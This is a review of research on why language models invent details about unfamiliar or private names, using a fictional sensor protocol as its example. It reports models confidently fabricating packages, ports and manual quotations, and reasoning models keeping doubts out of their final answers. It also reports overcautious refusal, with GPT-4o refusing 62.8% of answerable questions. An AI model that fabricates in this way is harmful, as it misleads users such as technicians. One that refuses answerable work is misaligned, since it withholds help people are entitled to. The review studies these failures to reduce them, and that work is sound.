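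The judge in this experiment was also a language model. It agreed with one author's labels on 94% of 138 replies. That is good agreement, but the author got this figure after reviewing every disagreement, so the comparison was not fully independent.

The 54% rate is much higher than the averages from PhantomBench, partly because the two studies count hallucinations differently. Of the ungrounded replies, 66% were confident fabrication and 19% were hedged compliance. Dasu and colleagues count hedged compliance as hallucination, whereas some of it would not count under PhantomBench's scoring. Excluding it entirely would lower the rate from 54% to about 44%. The kind of request probably explains some of the remaining difference, since a programmer who asks for code expects a finished file. The two experiments also used mostly different models, so the rates are hard to compare more closely.

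Large models' confident fabrications can be very detailed. When asked for a program built with an invented Rust compiler option, gpt-oss 120B described the option as unstable, specified the compiler version it needed, gave installation commands and added a table of symptoms and fixes. In another reply, it made up a sentence and presented it as a quotation from an Intel manual. People usually take such details as signs that a writer has consulted the documentation, so a fabricated account of Orrinfeld's protocol could look better sourced than an honest partial one.

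How often models fabricated depended more on how ordinary a request looked than on how impossible it was. They fabricated on 94% of requests that named a non-existent package from npm, the public collection of JavaScript packages, and on 87% of those that named a non-existent Rust package. The combined rate for well-known impossibilities, which covered impossible claims about speed, limits of machine learning and security myths, was 42%. When the request misspelled the name of a real package, the rate was only 14%. Neither an invented package name nor the name of a private protocol contains a misspelling to warn the model.

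The suite includes requests about fictional protocols, which seem the closest match for Orrinfeld. Dasu and colleagues show the rate for that group only as a bar in a chart, and their groups contain between 6 and 20 requests each. In a group of ten, a single request that every model gets wrong raises the rate by ten points, so they draw conclusions only from broader families. For plausible things that do not exist, the rates they give by model size work out at about 72% across the 17 models, which is a better guide than the bar for any single group.

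Running the code would catch most of these guesses, but not all. When a request named a plausible thing that did not exist, 77% of the fabricated replies would fail because they install, import or call something missing. In 18%, the model wrote ordinary working code and attached the invented name to it. An "Orrinfeld client" of this sort might be a normal MQTT program with a new label. It would install and start without errors, and the mistake would appear only when the program connected to a real sensor, or perhaps not until a sensor reported a fault.

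### Requests that sound like routine work

Dasu and colleagues put each request into one of ten frames. Requests that began "For our internal docs" led to fabrication 64% of the time, and requests to help modernise a service did so 63% of the time. The rate was 43% when users said they were learning the language and 44% for a casual "Quick question". Frames that added pressure fell in between, at 52% for a deadline and 56% for an instruction from a technical lead.

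The gap of about 21 points between the documentation frame and the two question frames is probably real, but its size is uncertain (95% interval: 8 to 34 points). Each request appeared in only one frame, so some frames may have had harder requests. Adjusting for the type of request did not change the order of the frames, but this does not completely rule out the problem.

Dasu and colleagues think the difference depends on whether a request sounds like something already approved or like an open question. That fits well with the results on presupposition. Someone who asks for documentation of a package assumes the package exists, so pointing out that it may not exist challenges the whole request. A learner's question leaves more room for the answer that the thing can't be done.

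This is a problem for private protocols, because people ask about them at work. Orrinfeld's technician is more likely to write "Write a short setup guide for the Orrinfeld Sensor Protocol" than "I'm learning about sensor protocols and wonder if you know this one". Requests with a phrase like "our internal docs" had the most fabrication of any frame in this experiment. Such a phrase could signal that the subject is private, but these requests were about supposedly public packages, so it was a weaker sign here.

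Wording still matters less than the subject of the request. Differences between requests explain 34% of the variation in outcomes, and differences between models explain 15%. At least 16 of the 17 models failed on 33 of the 270 requests. Most of those 33 named plausible packages that do not exist, and switching to a better model would have helped little with them.

### Larger models

Dasu and colleagues' results by model size show what a better model can and cannot be expected to fix. The table gives the percentage of replies that were ungrounded code.

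| Model size | All impossible requests | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible things that do not exist | Invented npm and Rust packages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 77 | 84 | 88 | 100 |
| 14 to 32 billion | 51 | 49 | 71 | 90 |
| 80 billion or more | 40 | 32 | 61 | 85 |

Larger models fabricate much less often when asked about theoretical impossibilities. This is expected, because textbooks and web pages discuss the famous ones, and a larger model can learn more of that material. The trend is weaker for plausible things that do not exist, and it falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A model has no comparable material to learn from about a package that nobody has published. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the experiment at 671 billion parameters, fabricated on every request for an invented npm or Rust package.

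Some of the apparent benefit of size may come from precision, because the twelve smaller models ran compressed, with their parameters stored at lower precision, while the five largest ran at full precision. The two gpt-oss models share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. They had the same overall rate of 46%, even though one has almost six times as many parameters as the other. But one of them also ran compressed, so this pair does not isolate the effect of size either.

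In PhantomBench, the largest model in a family sometimes did worse than the smallest. Among the Qwen 3 models, the rate for questions about where an invented event took place fell from 33.3% at 1.7 billion parameters to 16.1% at 14 billion, then rose to 43.1% at 32 billion. For questions about the meaning of invented terms, the rate was 26.4% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 50.9% for the 70-billion-parameter model. Jung and Gonen do not explain these increases. A larger model may have more related knowledge to build a convincing answer from, but nobody has tested that explanation on these names.

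*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) also found almost no effect of size among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. It tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no proper answer, drawn from 20 datasets. These include questions with false premises, questions about events after the model's training, and problems that lack a necessary fact. A small language model graded the replies and matched human labels on 88% of a sample, so small differences between models mean little. Still, it is fairly safe to conclude that a user can't count on a larger model to recognise a name that was not in its training data.

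### Reasoning models

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether reasoning models guess less, partly because the experiments compare different things. These models have had extra training to write out a long chain of working before they answer, which might help by giving them a chance to detect that they have no source.

| Experiment | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Two reasoning models against the ordinary models they came from | Abstention 24% lower on average |
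| Kirichenko and colleagues | One reasoning model, s1.1, with 512 to 4,096 tokens of working | Abstention unchanged or worse as working increased |
| Dasu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B against Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, which does not reason | 68% against 37% hallucinated |
| Dasu and colleagues | MiniMax-M3, a reasoning model, against 16 others | Lowest rate of all, at 23% |
| Jung and Gonen | GPT-OSS-20B at low and medium effort, meaning of terms | 54.8% at low effort, 41.0% at medium |

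Comparing reasoning models with their predecessors is the most informative, because most other things stay the same. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the extra training reduced abstention even in mathematics and science, where it had raised accuracy. To test this, they took ordinary problems and deleted the facts that came before the question. The reasoning models often made up the missing facts and then solved the problem. A model asked about Orrinfeld's error codes is in a similar position, because the question is sensible and could be answered if someone supplied the specification.

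They also followed the open Tülu 3 models through their stages of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning improved abstention on most kinds of unanswerable question but sharply reduced it on problems with missing context, which they suspect were rare in the training examples. A later stage, reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, lowered abstention again. This is some of the more direct evidence for the argument about right-or-wrong grading, because the drop was observed in real models rather than predicted from theory. However, the evidence comes from only one series of models, and the researchers offer the reward as a hypothesis for the drop.

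The effect of longer reasoning is less clear. Jung and Gonen conclude that more reasoning does not increase hallucination, because GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at medium effort than at low effort. But the model often ran out of tokens at medium effort, and their rates cover only the replies it finished. For questions about where a term came from, it finished 24.5% of its replies. The fall in the hallucination rate on those questions, from 72.7% to 43.9%, could be due entirely to which replies finished.

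The result for the meaning of terms is more reliable. The model finished 80.5% of those replies, and 41.0% of the finished ones were hallucinations. Even if every unfinished reply had been a hallucination, the rate would have been about 52.5%, still slightly below the 54.8% at low effort. So for this model and this question, more reasoning seemed to help a little. Kirichenko and colleagues got mixed results when they varied the effort setting of o1, a closed reasoning model from OpenAI.

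MiniMax-M3 is the best counterexample to the claim that reasoning makes guessing worse. It fabricated on 50% of requests for invented npm and Rust packages, compared with an average of 85% for large models. But on 28 of 361 requests, it used its entire limit of 16,384 tokens on reasoning and gave no answer. When Dasu and colleagues reran those 28 with eight times the limit, five still did not finish. They recommend treating an exhausted token limit as a sign that the task may be impossible, which seems sensible, although 8 of the 28 requests were solvable controls.

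Reasoning models also tend to express doubt in their working and then leave it out of the answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of uncertainty in the working than in the final replies, which remained definite. Similarly, Liu, Liu and colleagues report in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* that models given mathematics problems without the necessary conditions show some internal recognition that a problem has no solution but do not say so. A user who reads only the final answer about Orrinfeld's port could therefore miss a doubt the model wrote a few lines earlier.

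### From invented names to private protocols

The best reason to apply these results to private protocols is that Jung and Gonen found a correlation between how often models abstain on invented names and on rare real ones. Differences in abstention on rare names account for about 57% of the variation in abstention on invented names (the squared correlation, 0.755²), while differences on common names account for about 10% (0.322²). Most models also expressed uncertainty, asked for context or suggested a typing error in similar proportions when they abstained on invented names and on rare ones. On common names, they more often accepted that the thing existed and said that the question did not apply to it.

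This supports using invented names to find out which models and questions lead to more guessing, but not taking a rate from PhantomBench as the rate for private protocols. There is reason to expect more guessing about private protocols than about many of the names in the benchmark, because models fabricated most about things that sounded ordinary. Engineers choose sensible names, and one like "Orrinfeld Sensor Protocol" sounds much more ordinary than "entermolecule chemistry".

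The strongest objection is that both experiments give a model credit for flatly denying that something exists, which would be wrong about a private protocol. PhantomBench sorts some abstentions into finer categories but has none for flat denials. A model with a rate of 7.3% might therefore usually say "I have no information about this", which would serve Orrinfeld's technician well, or "This does not exist", which would not.

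For the same reason, the low error rates on direct questions about existence are less reassuring than they look. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 97% of invented terms acceptably when asked whether they existed. If it did so mostly by answering "no", it would also answer "no" about a real private protocol, which would be wrong. The results for questions about meaning, date and place apply better to private protocols, because inventing a detail is a mistake whether or not the name is real. A web search often helps with invented names because it finds nothing, but for a private protocol the same empty result could lead a model to deny that the protocol exists.

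The closed models in these experiments are no longer current (Gemini 2.5 in PhantomBench; GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro in AbstentionBench). Daniel Vaughan's blog post on the code benchmark describes a related result for newer models. According to the post, Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave 199,845 programming requests to five frontier models of 2026, which invented packages at rates between 4.62% and 6.10%. These rates are not comparable with the 94% for npm packages, because the models came up with these names themselves, while the npm names were already in the request. They show that newer models still invent packages, but not how those models would respond to an unfamiliar name from a user.

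Churilov's most useful finding for private protocols may be that all five models invented the same 127 package names. So models from different developers can make the same guess, presumably because they learned the same naming habits from similar text. If the technician asks a second chatbot about Orrinfeld's port and it also gives 8883, the agreement is weak evidence that the number is right.

Experiments with invented names also cannot measure how often a model guesses correctly. Every detail about entermolecule chemistry is wrong or meaningless because the field does not exist, whereas some guesses about a private protocol will be right. To measure how many are right, a researcher needs a real specification that the model has never seen.

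## Experiments with private interfaces and supplied documents

Software companies have many specifications that outsiders have never read, and researchers who get access to one can compare a model's guesses with the real details. They usually use an application programming interface (API), which is the set of functions that one piece of software offers to others, with their names, inputs and outputs. Like Orrinfeld's sensor protocol, an internal API follows convention in some places and not in others, and only the code or the documentation shows which.

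### Calls to a company's own code

In *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected 200 code snippets to study an internal project at Huawei. Half involved a call to a third-party library, and half a call to the project's own functions. Four models had to supply the calls. On average, 12.75% of their third-party calls and 85.25% of their project-specific calls contained a hallucination. The larger models did only slightly better than the smaller ones.

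Chen and colleagues count misused real functions and wrong arguments as hallucinations, so the 85.25% includes more than invented names. Code completion also leaves no natural way to answer "I don't know", so the figure measures how often a forced guess about private code is wrong, which may differ from how often a chat model would choose to guess. The surrounding code may have revealed the right answer for some of the 14.75% of calls without hallucinations.

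One of their examples, from a public project, shows how a sensible guess fails. The code has to check whether a character in a simulation will react to an event. The relevant class has a method called setReact, and programmers usually pair a "set" method with a "get" method. CodeLlama 7B followed that habit and wrote getReact, but the real method is willReact. The model might give Orrinfeld's port as 8883 in much the same way.

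All four models were small, with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, and developers have long since replaced them. *Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs* (2026) gave newer models unfamiliar functions that they could test with inputs of their choice. Hallucination accounted for only 0.7% of the failures of the three strongest models, Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 3 Flash. More often, they settled on a theory of what a function did and never tried an input that could prove it wrong.

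The two results are compatible. The 0.7% is a share of failures, not of replies, and these models could see what each function returned before they gave a final answer. A technician's chatbot can't send a test message to Orrinfeld's server unless someone connects it. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*, also expect more hallucination with private code, and say the lack of public data makes it harder to detect.

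### Success with the documentation supplied

An obvious remedy is to give the model the documentation. *To See is Not to Master* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Learning from Execution* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps. Both used two public libraries as stand-ins for private ones: ndonnx, for working with arrays of numbers, and numba-cuda, for running Python code on graphics processors. The libraries appeared in 2024 and changed a great deal in 2025, so the models had probably seen little or nothing of the versions tested.

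The table shows the percentage of tasks that the models tested by Li and colleagues solved at the first attempt. Each model attempted 169 tasks with ndonnx and 187 with numba-cuda. In one condition, it received only the task. In the other, it also received the specification of every function the task required, which is the best result a document search could return.

| Model | numba-cuda, without documents | numba-cuda, with documents | ndonnx, without documents | ndonnx, with documents |
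|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 26.1 | 27.4 | 12.2 | 44.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 52.9 | 53.5 | 24.3 | 51.5 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 52.4 | 56.7 | 34.9 | 56.2 |

Zhang and colleagues tested four other models and found gains of about 5 to 9 percentage points on numba-cuda. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 8.13% to 13.10%, and the much larger DeepSeek-V3 rose from 29.95% to 39.04%. The two papers share the test tasks and two authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent teams would be.

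Documents helped only a little on numba-cuda, partly because the models could already do much of the work without them. Li and colleagues explain that many of those tasks contain strong hints, which larger models can combine with general knowledge of graphics programming. Zhang and colleagues found that some programs passed by avoiding the unfamiliar library and doing the same work in ordinary code. Orrinfeld's technician can't do that, because the sensors work only with their own protocol. The ndonnx results are probably a better guide to the technician's case. Documents made a large difference there, but more than 40% of tasks remained unsolved.

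Most of the failures described in the two papers are ordinary errors, not guesses. In two of them, the model misapplied information that was in the prompt. In one, it passed unconverted data to a multiplication, although the specification said that at least one input had to be an ndonnx array. In the other, it used the sum of a row where the task called for the mean.

Some failures were still guesses. One program called a function named "average", which ndonnx does not have, even though the prompt described all the functions the task required. The guess may have come from NumPy, the most widely used array library for Python, which does have a function of that name. When Zhang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 the complete ndonnx documentation and asked it to write 200 exercises with solutions, 46% had obvious runtime errors, often because they called functions that do not exist or misused real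 ones. In the Huawei study, listing valid functions in the prompt roughly halved the average hallucination rate for project-specific calls, to 44%.

Practice improved results further. Zhang and colleagues had models write exercises for the new library, discarded those that failed automatic checks, and trained the models on the rest. This raised success rates by 13.53 to 31.66 points over the condition without documents. Li and colleagues left the models unchanged but kept notes from earlier attempts, including warnings about function names the models had invented. Adding these notes to retrieved documentation raised first-attempt success by 18.41 points on average.

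Both methods depend on running the code to see whether it works. Orrinfeld could do something similar with a test server and a spare sensor, but a hospital could not safely let a model learn its infusion procedure by trial and error.

### Finding the right passage

In the experiments with full specifications, someone had already picked out the right pages, but in practice software has to find them. Suppose Orrinfeld sets up an internal assistant for its technicians. The software first splits the sensor specification and other manuals into passages and indexes them. When a technician asks what error 7 means, the software scores every passage against the question, either by counting shared words, with rare words weighted more heavily, or by comparing numerical representations of meaning. It then copies the question and the few best passages into the model's context, and the model writes its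 answer.

Each step can fail without any sign in the reply. Suppose the software splits a table of error codes at a page break, and the second passage contains the line "7: clock out of step" but not the word "error". A search for "error 7" may then return a paragraph about how sensors log their errors. That paragraph comes from the right specification but doesn't mention code 7. If the model guesses what the code means, the guess will appear next to correct details and perhaps a citation.

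The getReact mistake happened this way. The software had fetched similar code from the project, but not the file that defined willReact. In the Huawei study, filling the prompt with the project's files in random order worked better than searching for similar snippets. Filling the prompt is feasible with a short specification, but a large project does not fit in the model's context.

The form of the document also matters. *RFCLLM* (Chen, Goldwasser and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) tested eight models on 16 public network protocols. Most protocols move through a series of states, such as "waiting for login" and "connected". One type of question named two states and asked which conditions would move the protocol from the first to the second. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from three of the newer models.

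| What the model received | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 | 22 | 24 |
| Passages chosen by ChatGPT | 15 | 25 | 22 |
| Passages chosen by an expert | 23 | 29 | 28 |
| A table of all the state changes | 89 | 92 | 92 |

Passages chosen by another model hardly improved accuracy over no document, while a table the researchers had prepared by hand raised it to around 90%. Part of this gap comes from strict marking, since an answer failed if it gave only half of a two-part condition or added irrelevant text. With the table, a model could also more or less copy the answer. Even so, the result suggests that Orrinfeld's assistant would answer more reliably if given a table of error codes instead of the pages of prose that explain them.

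The experiment provides less evidence about guessing. The prompts told the model that it was an expert who knew the protocol very well, which discourages it from declining to answer, and the scores do not distinguish confident errors from hesitant ones. For questions that asked for every route between two states, most models' mistakes were omissions rather than invented routes. The researchers also did not test message fields or error handling, the details that Orrinfeld's technician wants. Because these protocols are public, the scores without documents partly reflect what the models remembered from training, and would presumably be lower for a private protocol.

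### Documents that cover part of the question

Often the document is the right one but doesn't contain the answer. Suppose the technician pastes in the first ten pages of the specification, which give the port and the message fields but refer to an appendix for the error codes. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient for a question if it contains the information needed for a definite and plausible answer. The ten pages are sufficient for "Which port does it use?" but not for "What does error 7 mean?". The definition does not require the answer to be true, so an outdated specification with last year's port is also sufficient for the port question.

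Joren and colleagues found that models abstained less when given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Much of this decline is appropriate, because the documents make some questions answerable. More worryingly, when the documents were insufficient, the models still tended to give a wrong answer more often than they abstained, though Claude abstained more than the others. Joren and colleagues suggest that any text in the context may make a model more confident, whether or not it contains the answer.

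The models also answered between 35% and 62% of the questions correctly even when the documents were insufficient. Sometimes they remembered the answer from training, and sometimes the question had only two possible answers. Neither would help much with error 7, because the model has never seen the appendix and an error code could mean dozens of things.

In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) measured gap-filling more directly. They started with questions that leading models could answer from the supplied text, then altered the question or the text so that a careful reader would have to decline to answer. For example, they removed a necessary fact, added a contradiction, or asked for more detail than the text gave. They told the models to either answer or reply with one of several refusal codes, each standing for a reason.

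Given a single document, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 21.5% of the questions it should have refused, and the Claude models answered about 11%. Given ten passages from several documents, Amazon's Nova Premier answered 53.7%. None of these models is current. Models are probably less likely to decline in an ordinary chat, which doesn't offer them a list of refusal codes as the experiment did.

Models can also be too cautious. GPT-4o refused 62.8% of questions that it should have answered despite their minor flaws. The paper reports that GPT-4o answered 4.3% of the unanswerable questions, but elsewhere implies that it answered 11.6%. Either figure would make it one of the more careful models, but a technician would soon stop using an assistant that refused most questions the specification did answer.

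Whether a model refuses to answer seems to depend heavily on what kind of information is missing. When the text lacked the fact, the models refused and gave the correct reason in 76% to 98% of single-document cases. When the question asked for finer detail than the text contained, the best model did so in only 31.1%. This suggests that an assistant might decline to explain error 7 if the appendix is missing, but still guess when a technician asks for the reporting interval in seconds and the specification says only that sensors report "several times an hour".

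These percentages exaggerate the contrast. A refusal counted as correct only if it gave the right reason, and the models also cited "missing information" when the problem was something else. Their score on missing facts is therefore too high, and some sensible refusals of other kinds were counted as wrong. Letting Claude 4 Sonnet reason for up to 4,096 tokens before answering improved its refusals by less than one point.

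A document can also contain the relevant sentence but leave its meaning unclear. *RFCLLM* describes a case from SCTP, a public protocol for carrying data between computers. The specification tells a computer that receives an unexpected opening message to reply with the "same parameters" it sent before. These include identifying tags, whose roles swap depending on which way a message travels. A reader who doesn't know this can choose the wrong tag, which would allow an attacker to hijack the connection. Orrinfeld's engineers may share similar background knowledge that they never wrote down. A model would have to guess at it, and could cite the right page but misinterpret it.

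One way to reduce guessing is to check whether the context is sufficient before showing an answer. Joren and colleagues had a separate model judge this, then combined its judgement with the answering model's estimate of its own confidence. The system abstained when the combined score was too low. This raised the proportion of given answers that were correct by 2% to 10%. Their most accurate judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

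They rejected the simpler rule of abstaining whenever the context is insufficient, because models answer many such questions correctly anyway. That objection is much weaker for a private protocol. The model cannot recall the specification from training, so Orrinfeld would lose few correct answers by using the simpler rule for its own documents.

### Web search and similar names

Jung and Gonen observed that empty search results often help a model abstain when asked about invented names. An empty result puts into words that the model lacks a source, which nothing in the context would otherwise show. The same should apply to a private protocol, provided that the model reports only that it found nothing public and does not deny that the protocol exists. The technician then knows to look inside the company.

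Search engines rarely return nothing. A search for the Orrinfeld Sensor Protocol would probably bring up general pages about sensors and MQTT. The experiments with insufficient documents suggest that such pages could make a model more likely to guess, because they are on the right topic but lack the answer.

A similar name is even more dangerous. If an unrelated maker of weather stations has published an Orrin Field Sensor Protocol, which uses port 9100 and defines error 7 as a low battery, the assistant might find that page and give both details with a working link. Both details have a source, but the claim that they apply to Orrinfeld's sensors is an unflagged guess, and the link makes it harder to notice. Company protocols often go by abbreviations that many organisations may share, so the risk is greater when a technician types only "OSP".

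Joren and colleagues discuss a related case in which someone asks what sport Mia plays and the context describes two people called Mia. The model can answer well by describing both. But a web search for a private protocol returns only the public protocol with the same name, so nothing in the context shows that there are two. A check for sufficient context might not help either, because the page contains a plausible answer.

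The technician can often tell whether the page describes the right protocol by checking it against one fact from their own system. If the log shows a sensor using port 8883 and the page gives 9100, the page is probably about something else. A mismatch is more informative than a match because many unrelated protocols share a port.

### Checking a reply against the specification

Software can catch some guesses by comparing the reply with a list of what exists, which for code is the library's own definitions. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026) checked programs this way on a set of 51 changes from one Android function to another, and everything it flagged was a real hallucination. A program with an invented element could still score nearly 0.96 on CodeBLEU, which measures similarity to a reference solution, so a high score is poor evidence that every name in the program exists.

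Static analysis tools, which inspect code without running it, can miss many library hallucinations. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) studied such tools for Python in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*. Across three sets of tasks with public libraries, between 8.1% and 40% of the models' replies used library features that do not exist. The tools caught between 14% and 85% of library hallucinations, depending on the model and the tasks, and almost everything they flagged as a hallucination was one. For the stronger models' code, one of the tools, Pyright, was more reliable than OpenAI's o3-mini at judging the same programs.

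Miranda-Pena and colleagues also read a sample of the errors by hand and identified those that no such tool could plausibly catch. They estimate that even an ideal tool would catch only 48.5% to 77% of errors, depending on the sample. This is partly because Python often does not fix a value's type until the program runs, so a tool may not be able to tell which functions apply to it.

Orrinfeld could build a simple checker from a list of its message fields and error codes. If the specification uses the field name sensor_ref and its error codes stop at 9, the checker would flag a reply that used device_id or error code 12. It would miss a reply that wrongly described error 7 as a low battery, unless the list included the meanings and the software could compare them with the wording of the reply. The method is harder to apply to clinical or laboratory procedures, where the important details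 are often quantities and the order of steps, written in ordinary sentences.

A stricter method prevents the model from writing an unlisted name. Chen, Jiang and colleagues arranged a project's valid function names in a tree that branches wherever two names diverge. A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each from a ranked list. While the model writes a function name, their software blocks every token that does not continue a name in the tree. In the earlier example, the model could still continue "get" into a real method such as getCurrentActivity, but not into getReact.

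This method, combined with better project information in the prompt, reduced the share of calls with hallucinations by an average of 59.41% on 109 examples from Huawei's internal projects. It added about 0.03 seconds of processing time. The method requires control over how the model chooses its tokens, so someone typing into a public chatbot can't use it.

Blocking invalid names can also hide the model's doubt. Suppose Orrinfeld's assistant may write only field names from the specification, and a technician asks which field reports humidity. If the protocol has no such field, the assistant must still choose a real one, perhaps temp_raw. An invented name such as "humidity" would fail when the technician tried it, but temp_raw will return a number. The permitted replies therefore need to include "The specification does not define this".

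## What happens inside a model when a name is unfamiliar

To learn why one unfamiliar name leads to "I don't know" and another to an invented port number, researchers have studied the numbers a model computes as it reads a question. They have found signals that track whether a name is familiar, and changing those signals can make some models decline to answer or invent an answer. It is less certain how much models rely on these signals in ordinary use. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), says it is unclear whether language models can genuinely monitor their own knowledge.

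### Features, directions and steering

A model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it holds a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In Qwen3-4B, an open model with 36 layers, each activation contains 2,560 numbers.

A single number in an activation rarely means much, so researchers look for a direction, a fixed pattern across all 2,560 numbers that can be present more or less strongly. One way to find a direction is to average the activations for many questions about real novels, do the same for made-up novels, and subtract one average from the other.

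Another way is to train a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

activation ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

Each d is a direction, each a is its strength (usually zero), and b is a constant. Researchers call each dictionary entry a feature and work out what it stands for by reading the texts that activate it.

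A feature that is active whenever a model declines to answer might still have no influence on the reply. A speedometer needle follows the speed of a car, but pushing the needle doesn't make the car go faster. To test for influence, researchers change the activation while the model is running:

new activation = activation + α × d

A positive α strengthens the direction and a negative α suppresses it. Researchers call this steering. They repeat the test with random directions, because any large enough disturbance may change a reply. They can also edit the model's parameters so that no part of the model can produce the direction.

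### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, collected nearly 35,000 names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They asked two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 to complete facts about each one. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest.

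They then scored every feature by how much more often it was active on one group than on the other. They ranked each feature by its worst score across the four types of name, so a feature that worked only for basketball players could not rank first. The best features were in the middle layers. In the smaller model, one was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". In ordinary web text, the features' correlation with the predictability of a word was never above 0.067 in the three models tested, so they do not simply mark words that are hard to predict.

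When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. When they removed that feature's direction from the model's parameters, it declined far fewer than usual. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent an answer to a question it normally declined, about a nonexistent player named Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known-name feature did not reduce refusals at all.

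The dictionary of features came from the base model, so the model seems to have learned during pretraining to distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Post-training may then have connected that signal to declining to answer.

The signal also affects how the model recalls facts. Early layers gather the words of a name into its last token, and later components called attention heads copy facts from there to the point where the answer begins. Two such heads in Gemma 2 2B extract "Raptors" and "Clippers" from the name of the basketball player Kawhi Leonard. These heads attend less to unknown names, and strengthening the unknown-name feature made them attend less to known names too. But in Gemma 2 9B, the top unknown-name feature reduced attention significantly more than a random feature in only one of ten comparisons.

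A model may have this signal and still answer poorly when asked directly whether it knows a name. Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" when asked whether it was sure it knew a player or film, even for names it did not know. Steering shifted those answers only a little. If a technician first asks "Do you know the Orrinfeld Sensor Protocol?", a yes is therefore weak evidence that the model does.

### Whether the model uses the signal

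The steering in these experiments was very strong, with an added pattern about twice as large as the activation itself. It also had side effects, as in one series of replies about where a player called Leo Barnhorst was born. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B answered Berlin. At a strength of 200 it declined to answer, at 500 it described him as a professional soccer player, and at 800 it changed his name to Leo Barnhart.

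Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested whether changes of a natural size have the same effect. They paired each question about an unknown name with a similar question about a known one and recorded the feature's value in both. They then copied the value from the unknown name into the run with the known name, and measured:

strength = rise in declining after copying ÷ natural difference in declining

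Suppose a model declines 60% of questions about unknown names and 10% of those about known names. If copying the value raises the 10% to 15%, the strength is 5/50, or 0.1. A strength of 1 would mean that the feature alone reproduces the whole difference.

Copying the values of the features that Ferrando and colleagues had published transferred only a small fraction of the difference. The model declined more often only when Che and Li pushed the unknown-name feature beyond its natural range. When a question used a rare alias for something the model knew, copying the known-name feature's value from the common name did not restore accuracy. A direction for refusing instructions did change behaviour at natural values, so the method can detect an effect when one exists.

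This weakens the original conclusion considerably. The features indicate familiarity well, and forcing them hard enough changes replies, but the model seems to depend on them only a little in normal use. Other parts of the model may carry the same information. Directions found by subtraction also gave mixed results. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the natural value had a strong effect and removing it had a weak one, while in Gemma removing it had more effect. A single switch for unfamiliar names therefore seems unlikely.

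### A default of declining

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how several groups of features work together in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million features and used it to map which features strengthen or weaken others. They checked the map by changing features in the original model.

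Given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format, the model continued with "pickleball". Given the same question in a chat, it responded with an apology and a statement that it could find no definite record of him. In the chat, features related to sport still favoured naming one, but a group of "can't answer" features had a stronger effect. Those features received input from others active in any conversation with an assistant, which suggests that declining is the default. Features for unfamiliar names further strengthened the tendency to decline.

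A question about Michael Jordan activates features for known people and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball". The table shows what happened when the researchers changed the features.

| Question | Change | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | None | Declines |
| Michael Batkin's sport | Known-answer features strengthened | A seemingly random sport, sometimes chess |
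| Michael Jordan's sport | None | Basketball |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Known-answer features suppressed | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Unfamiliar-name features strengthened | Still no refusal |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | None | A famous paper he did not write |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Known-answer features strongly suppressed | Declines |

The Karpathy case shows how the mechanism can fail. Karpathy is a well-known AI researcher, and his name activated some of the known-answer features, though less strongly than Jordan's did. This was apparently enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model lacked information about which papers he had written. It then named a plausible paper from his field, but it declined when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who is one of the study's authors.

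Lindsey and colleagues did not expect the fifth result in the table, and they conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They also needed changes that were large compared with the features' natural values, so the objection that Che and Li later raised about steering may apply here. Their method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes.

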